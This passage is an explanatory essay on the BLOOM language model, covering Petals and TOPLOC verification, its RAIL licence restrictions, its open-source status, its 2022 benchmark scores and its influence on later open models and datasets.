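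TOPLOC rejects a result if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their rough size, and it also limits smaller differences. Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 such mismatches, while secretly altered prompts produced at least 67 and a different model at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues explain that a provider could cheat by writing the text with a small model and using the large one only to produce the proof. Slight changes to a prompt or to the weights are also hard to detect.

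*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a decentralised training project that used TOPLOC to audit untrusted computers, with random checks and penalties for invalid work. Applying TOPLOC to Petals would be harder, because its experiments covered providers that run a whole model, whereas a dishonest Petals server might hold three blocks in the middle of a chain. Someone would have to check each server's output separately, using a trusted copy of those blocks. Most Petals users need the system because they have no such copy of BLOOM.

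Petals also lets people use the swarm without contributing a GPU, but if too many do, the servers become overloaded. The early project page promised volunteers "bloom points" to spend on faster service or perhaps exchange for other rewards. Petals apparently never introduced them, since *SwarmHarness* (2026) describes it as lacking any incentive layer. *SwarmHarness* also reports that Petals had more than 800 active contributors at its peak, but neither Petals paper contains that figure.

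### Whether Petals still serves BLOOM

Development of Petals has almost stopped. In mid-2026, Ecosyste.ms dated the last release to 6 September 2023 and the last code update to 7 September 2024. In the year to October 2025, the maintainers accepted none of the five proposed changes to the code. The Petals chatbot's code has not changed since April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

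These dates don't show whether the public swarm still runs, because old software can keep working as long as volunteers keep their servers on. To serve BLOOM, volunteers would have to host all 70 of its blocks at once, which takes roughly 176 gigabytes of GPU memory in total. Whether anyone still does this is unconfirmed.

Volunteers now seem unlikely to host BLOOM through Petals, because the project has moved on to other models. The Petals release page from January 2023 used BLOOM as its example. The later package page still lists BLOOM as supported but uses a version of Meta's Llama 2 as its example, and the project description indexed by Ecosyste.ms uses Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters.

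## Judging what BLOOM did for open language models

Few people have a reason to run BLOOM today, so its importance depends on what it gave researchers in 2022 and what later projects took from it. Its licence has had more influence than the model.

### What BigScience released

BigScience released BLOOM's weights for free download, along with five smaller versions, the training logs and a model card describing the model's intended uses and limits. It released the code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use.

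Meta's OPT-175B was almost the same size as BLOOM, but its licence permitted only research uses. Tarkowski points out in *On the emerging landscape of open AI* that Meta did not describe the release as open. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B under Apache 2.0 in early 2022, and had already published the model's training text, a collection called the Pile. BLOOM was therefore easier to obtain than OPT-175B but less open than GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of BLOOM's size.

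BLOOM's main shortcoming was its training text, the ROOTS corpus, which contains 1.61 terabytes in 498 components. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% of the text came from sources that participants chose and documented, and 38% from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web text. Any three people fluent in a language could add that language to the project if they agreed to select its sources and guide how the engineers processed them.

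Le Scao and colleagues report that BigScience could distribute only 223 of the 498 components, or 45%. Their share of the text may differ, because some components are far larger than others. Users had to commit to BigScience's ethical charter before downloading them. BigScience withheld the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the owners. For example, it had sought permission from *Le Monde* to use the newspaper's articles within the project, and such permission doesn't automatically cover sharing them outside it. Researchers who needed the whole collection could apply to join the teams analysing it.

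### The licence and its thirteen restrictions

BigScience released BLOOM's weights under a Responsible AI License (RAIL) dated 19 May 2022. Anyone who accepts its 13 restrictions may use, change and share BLOOM free of charge, and may offer it as an online service. The full text is in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022).

Nine of the restrictions cover illegal or harmful conduct in general. Users must not:

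- break the law
- exploit or harm minors
- spread false information in order to harm people
- spread personal information that could harm people
- defame or harass others
- impersonate others
- manipulate vulnerable groups in harmful ways
- discriminate on the basis of legally protected characteristics
- discriminate on the basis of social behaviour or predicted personality

The remaining four restrictions prohibit particular uses: publishing machine-written text without saying so, making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, giving medical advice, and doing work for the justice system, police, or immigration and asylum authorities.

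Anyone who distributes BLOOM, a modified version of it, or a new model trained on its output to imitate it must include these restrictions in their own legal terms. A company therefore can't avoid the restrictions by adjusting the weights and renaming the model.

BigScience (2022) explains in the preamble that language models can harm the public, for instance through racial discrimination or the mishandling of sensitive information, and that it wanted to combine openness with responsible use. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the proposal for a panel discussion, similarly argues that openness alone does nothing about negligent or malicious users. A licence also has legal force, which a code of ethics lacks.

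It is much less clear who would enforce BLOOM's licence. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell considers a later licence based on it. If BigScience released a model, a company improved it, and someone misused the improved version, by default only the owner of the intellectual property could sue. That might be the original contributors or the company, depending on the details. BLOOM's own licence seems to have the same problem, because it names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", and more than 1,200 people had registered.

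BigScience would also struggle to detect violations, since people can run the model in private. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigScience has no obvious way to reach a copy on someone else's computer. Tarkowski cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argued that use restrictions are ineffective.

Some restrictions also affect harmless users. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public thread BigScience opened for comments, one user expressed "serious concern" about the rule on labelling machine-written text. The rule applies "in any context", so, taken literally, it covers someone who posts a restaurant review that BLOOM helped write.

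The restrictions also keep BLOOM from counting as open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative's standard definition, listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", but BLOOM's licence excludes medical advice and police work.

The Initiative later wrote a separate definition for AI, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which requires developers to provide the necessary code, data and parameters on terms the Initiative approves. The data requirement does not necessarily count against ROOTS. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* explains that developers need not hand over data that isn't public, but must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

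When the Open Source Initiative assessed existing models, it concluded that BLOOM would pass if BigScience changed the licence. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components. The licence, rather than the closed parts of ROOTS, therefore kept BLOOM from passing.

Some people think this approach gives the licence too much weight. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, one participant accepted that BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM further trained to follow instructions, was not open source, but saw little meaningful openness in Mistral's models, which have Apache 2.0 weights but undisclosed data and code. This is a strong point for research, because someone checking whether a test question was in a model's training data needs that data, which a more permissive licence for the weights doesn't provide.

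### How good BLOOM was in 2022

BLOOM was mediocre in English even when it was new. HELM, a broad English-language benchmark, gave each model five worked examples per task. Le Scao and colleagues report that BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, released roughly two years earlier in 2020, and less accurate than OPT and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was one of the best models for fairness, but it was slightly more toxic than average, and its confidence poorly predicted whether it was right.

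Le Scao and colleagues ran their own tests, giving the models one example per task, and BLOOM matched or beat OPT on a set of English tasks. They took this as a sign that training on many languages had not weakened BLOOM's English. But the models' average scores were close to chance on most of those tasks, so HELM is better evidence.

BLOOM was also weak at programming. HumanEval asks a model to write short programs and runs each one to see whether it works.

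| Model | Parameters | Correct on the first try | At least one correct in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 15.5% | 55.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

OpenAI's Codex had extra training on code alone, whereas code made up only about 11% of ROOTS. Laurençon and colleagues also disclose that a bug removed all GitHub code without a GPL licence. That may have lowered BLOOM's score, although nobody seems to have measured the effect.

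BLOOM's many languages should have helped it with translation. Le Scao and colleagues gave it one example and compared it with M2M-100, a model built for translation. The scores measure overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Translation | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Arabic to English | 40.3 | 25.5 |
| English to Chinese | 26.7 | 19.3 |
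| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Yoruba to Swahili | 0.9 | 1.9 |

BLOOM translated well between major languages, but the version of M2M-100 it was compared with was small, with 615 million parameters. On an older English-to-French test, M2M-100 scored 43.8, while BLOOM scored 34.2 with its best prompt.

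BLOOM's translations between Swahili and Yoruba were useless. Yoruba seems to be the main problem, because BLOOM translated Swahili into English well but failed with Yoruba in every pairing. Le Scao and colleagues blame a lack of training text and write that each language had fewer than 50,000 tokens. Their own list of languages contradicts that figure. It gives 236 megabytes of Swahili and 90 of Yoruba, which would be about 50 million and 19 million tokens at the ROOTS average of 4.7 bytes per token. Both are still tiny shares of the 341 billion tokens in ROOTS.

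BLOOM's size made the shortage of text worse, because it had few training tokens for each parameter:

366 billion ÷ 176 billion ≈ 2.1 tokens per parameter

In 2022, while BLOOM was training, Hoffmann and colleagues published a study of how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. They recommended roughly 20 tokens per parameter, almost ten times BLOOM's ratio. BigScience repeated 25 billion tokens in response, but it was too late to change the model's size.

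The cost of training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the same budget could have paid for a model of N parameters and 20N tokens:

N × 20N = (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹)

N ≈ 57 billion parameters, with about 1.1 trillion tokens

By this estimate, BigScience could have trained a better model a third of BLOOM's size. Its weights would have fitted on two 80-gigabyte GPUs instead of five, which would have helped the people who later needed Petals. But BigScience would have needed more than three times as much text as ROOTS contained, or to repeat ROOTS several times in training.

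### What later projects took from BLOOM

BLOOM's clearest influence was on licensing. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative, which promotes licences like BLOOM's, calls BLOOM's the first open licence written specifically for a machine-learning model. It says many people asked whether they could redistribute BLOOM, so the Initiative and BigScience wrote a general version for any AI model and put "Open" in its name to make clear that redistribution was allowed. In August 2022 the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a licence that Tarkowski describes as a derivative.

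BigCode, an open collaboration backed by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built the StarCoder models for programming. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* states that its restrictions are "mainly inspired by BigScience's approach" and that the licence is not open source. BigCode also resembles BigScience in its open, volunteer-based organisation and its support from Hugging Face, but the statement about inspiration covers only the licence.

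OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, resembles BLOOM, but it passed the Open Source Initiative's assessment and so gained the open-source status that BLOOM's licence prevented. The two projects are weakly linked through Kyle Lo of the Allen Institute, who co-wrote the ROOTS paper. He knew BigScience's work from the inside, but that doesn't show that OLMo's developers modelled their project on it.

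Apertus, a Swiss model from 2025, was developed more like BLOOM was. Mozilla describes it as a national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers, releasing the weights, data and code. BigScience had already shown that a public machine could train a very large model, and the Swiss team may well have learned from that. But a public consortium without its own GPUs would probably have used a public supercomputer anyway.

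Companies, most of them Chinese, now make the leading open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of key releases that begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and leaves out BLOOM. Nine of the timeline's ten entries since the start of 2025 are Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. BLOOM's gap of about two years comes from a different benchmark, but the difference is too large for the choice of benchmark to explain.

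Today's leading open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than BLOOM was, but their developers disclose less than BigScience did. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. BigScience showed that a large collaboration could document its data in detail, but the most successful developers of open-weight models have not followed its example.

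### Weights that nobody can recall

BigScience could stop distributing BLOOM, but it couldn't take back the copies people already had. The developer of an open-weight model can't block a dangerous use when it finds one, as a company that runs a model as a service can, and a licence restrains only people willing to obey it.

BLOOM probably added little danger, because its abilities were modest and it needed a lot of hardware. The objection is stronger for current models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A licence like BLOOM's is unlikely to deter many criminals from using such a model, since it would only make their crime a breach of contract as well.

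Supporters of open release point to its benefits for researchers in poorer countries, who often can't afford the computing power for language models, according to *Inside a radical new project to democratize AI* (2022). With BLOOM, they could adapt a finished model to their own languages instead of training one. Chris Emezue, a researcher at the African-language group Masakhane and an intern at Hugging Face, called the inclusion of African languages "a very good and important step".

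This argument is stronger for Arabic or Spanish than for most African languages. Text in the Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, made up only 0.4 gigabytes of ROOTS, or less than 0.03%. Researchers could add their own text, but they still had to find a way to run the model.

Chatham House offers a broader defence, arguing that concentrated control of AI is itself a fundamental risk that only wider access can reduce. It cites BLOOM as a "fully open" model, which is too generous because much of ROOTS stayed closed. BLOOM let researchers study a large model without a company's permission, but it did less to reduce the power of leading companies, whose models were already better.

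### Why ROOTS stayed partly closed

Ryabinin later co-authored *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman et al., 2025), which addresses the kind of problem that BigScience had faced with ROOTS. The paper draws on a meeting of 30 scholars and practitioners that Mozilla and EleutherAI held in June 2024. Its 39 authors are listed in three tiers, with Ryabinin and Thomas Wolf in the third, "Contributors". The paper doesn't discuss ROOTS, but several of the obstacles it describes help to explain why BigScience couldn't release everything.

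Copyright law differs between countries, so the same book may be free to copy in one and protected in another. This makes copyright especially hard to clear for a collection in 46 languages. Licence information is also unreliable, because a web page may carry a Creative Commons notice that applies only to one photograph, and software can find the notice but can't determine what it covers. Volunteer projects often have no legal entity to take responsibility if someone sues. BigScience tried to set up an international organisation to govern its data, but didn't finish before training began.

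The Pile was easier to download than ROOTS partly because EleutherAI accepted more legal risk. Baack and colleagues note that EleutherAI openly acknowledged including unlicensed text in the Pile. They distinguish data that people can download from data that people have a legal right to reuse, and the Pile as a whole was only the first kind.

Baack and colleagues recommend recording the source and licence of every document, and BigScience kept enough information to trace documents to their sources. Baack and colleagues also propose a legal "safe harbor", which would give organisations time to correct licensing mistakes before facing penalties. They don't think every dataset should be open to everyone.

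The paper advises dataset builders to set terms of use only if there is a clear way to enforce them. BLOOM's licence would have trouble meeting that standard, but the advice concerns datasets, so it isn't evidence that Ryabinin opposed the licence. The paper also lists RAIL licences as an emerging approach that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted.

EleutherAI's next collection, the Common Pile, shows how much text a stricter approach to licences leaves. Only about 15% of the papers on one large preprint server had suitable licences, but EleutherAI gathered 222 billion words from pages with Creative Commons notices in 52 snapshots of the web. That is comparable in size to ROOTS, although EleutherAI was still checking how accurately its software had identified the licences.
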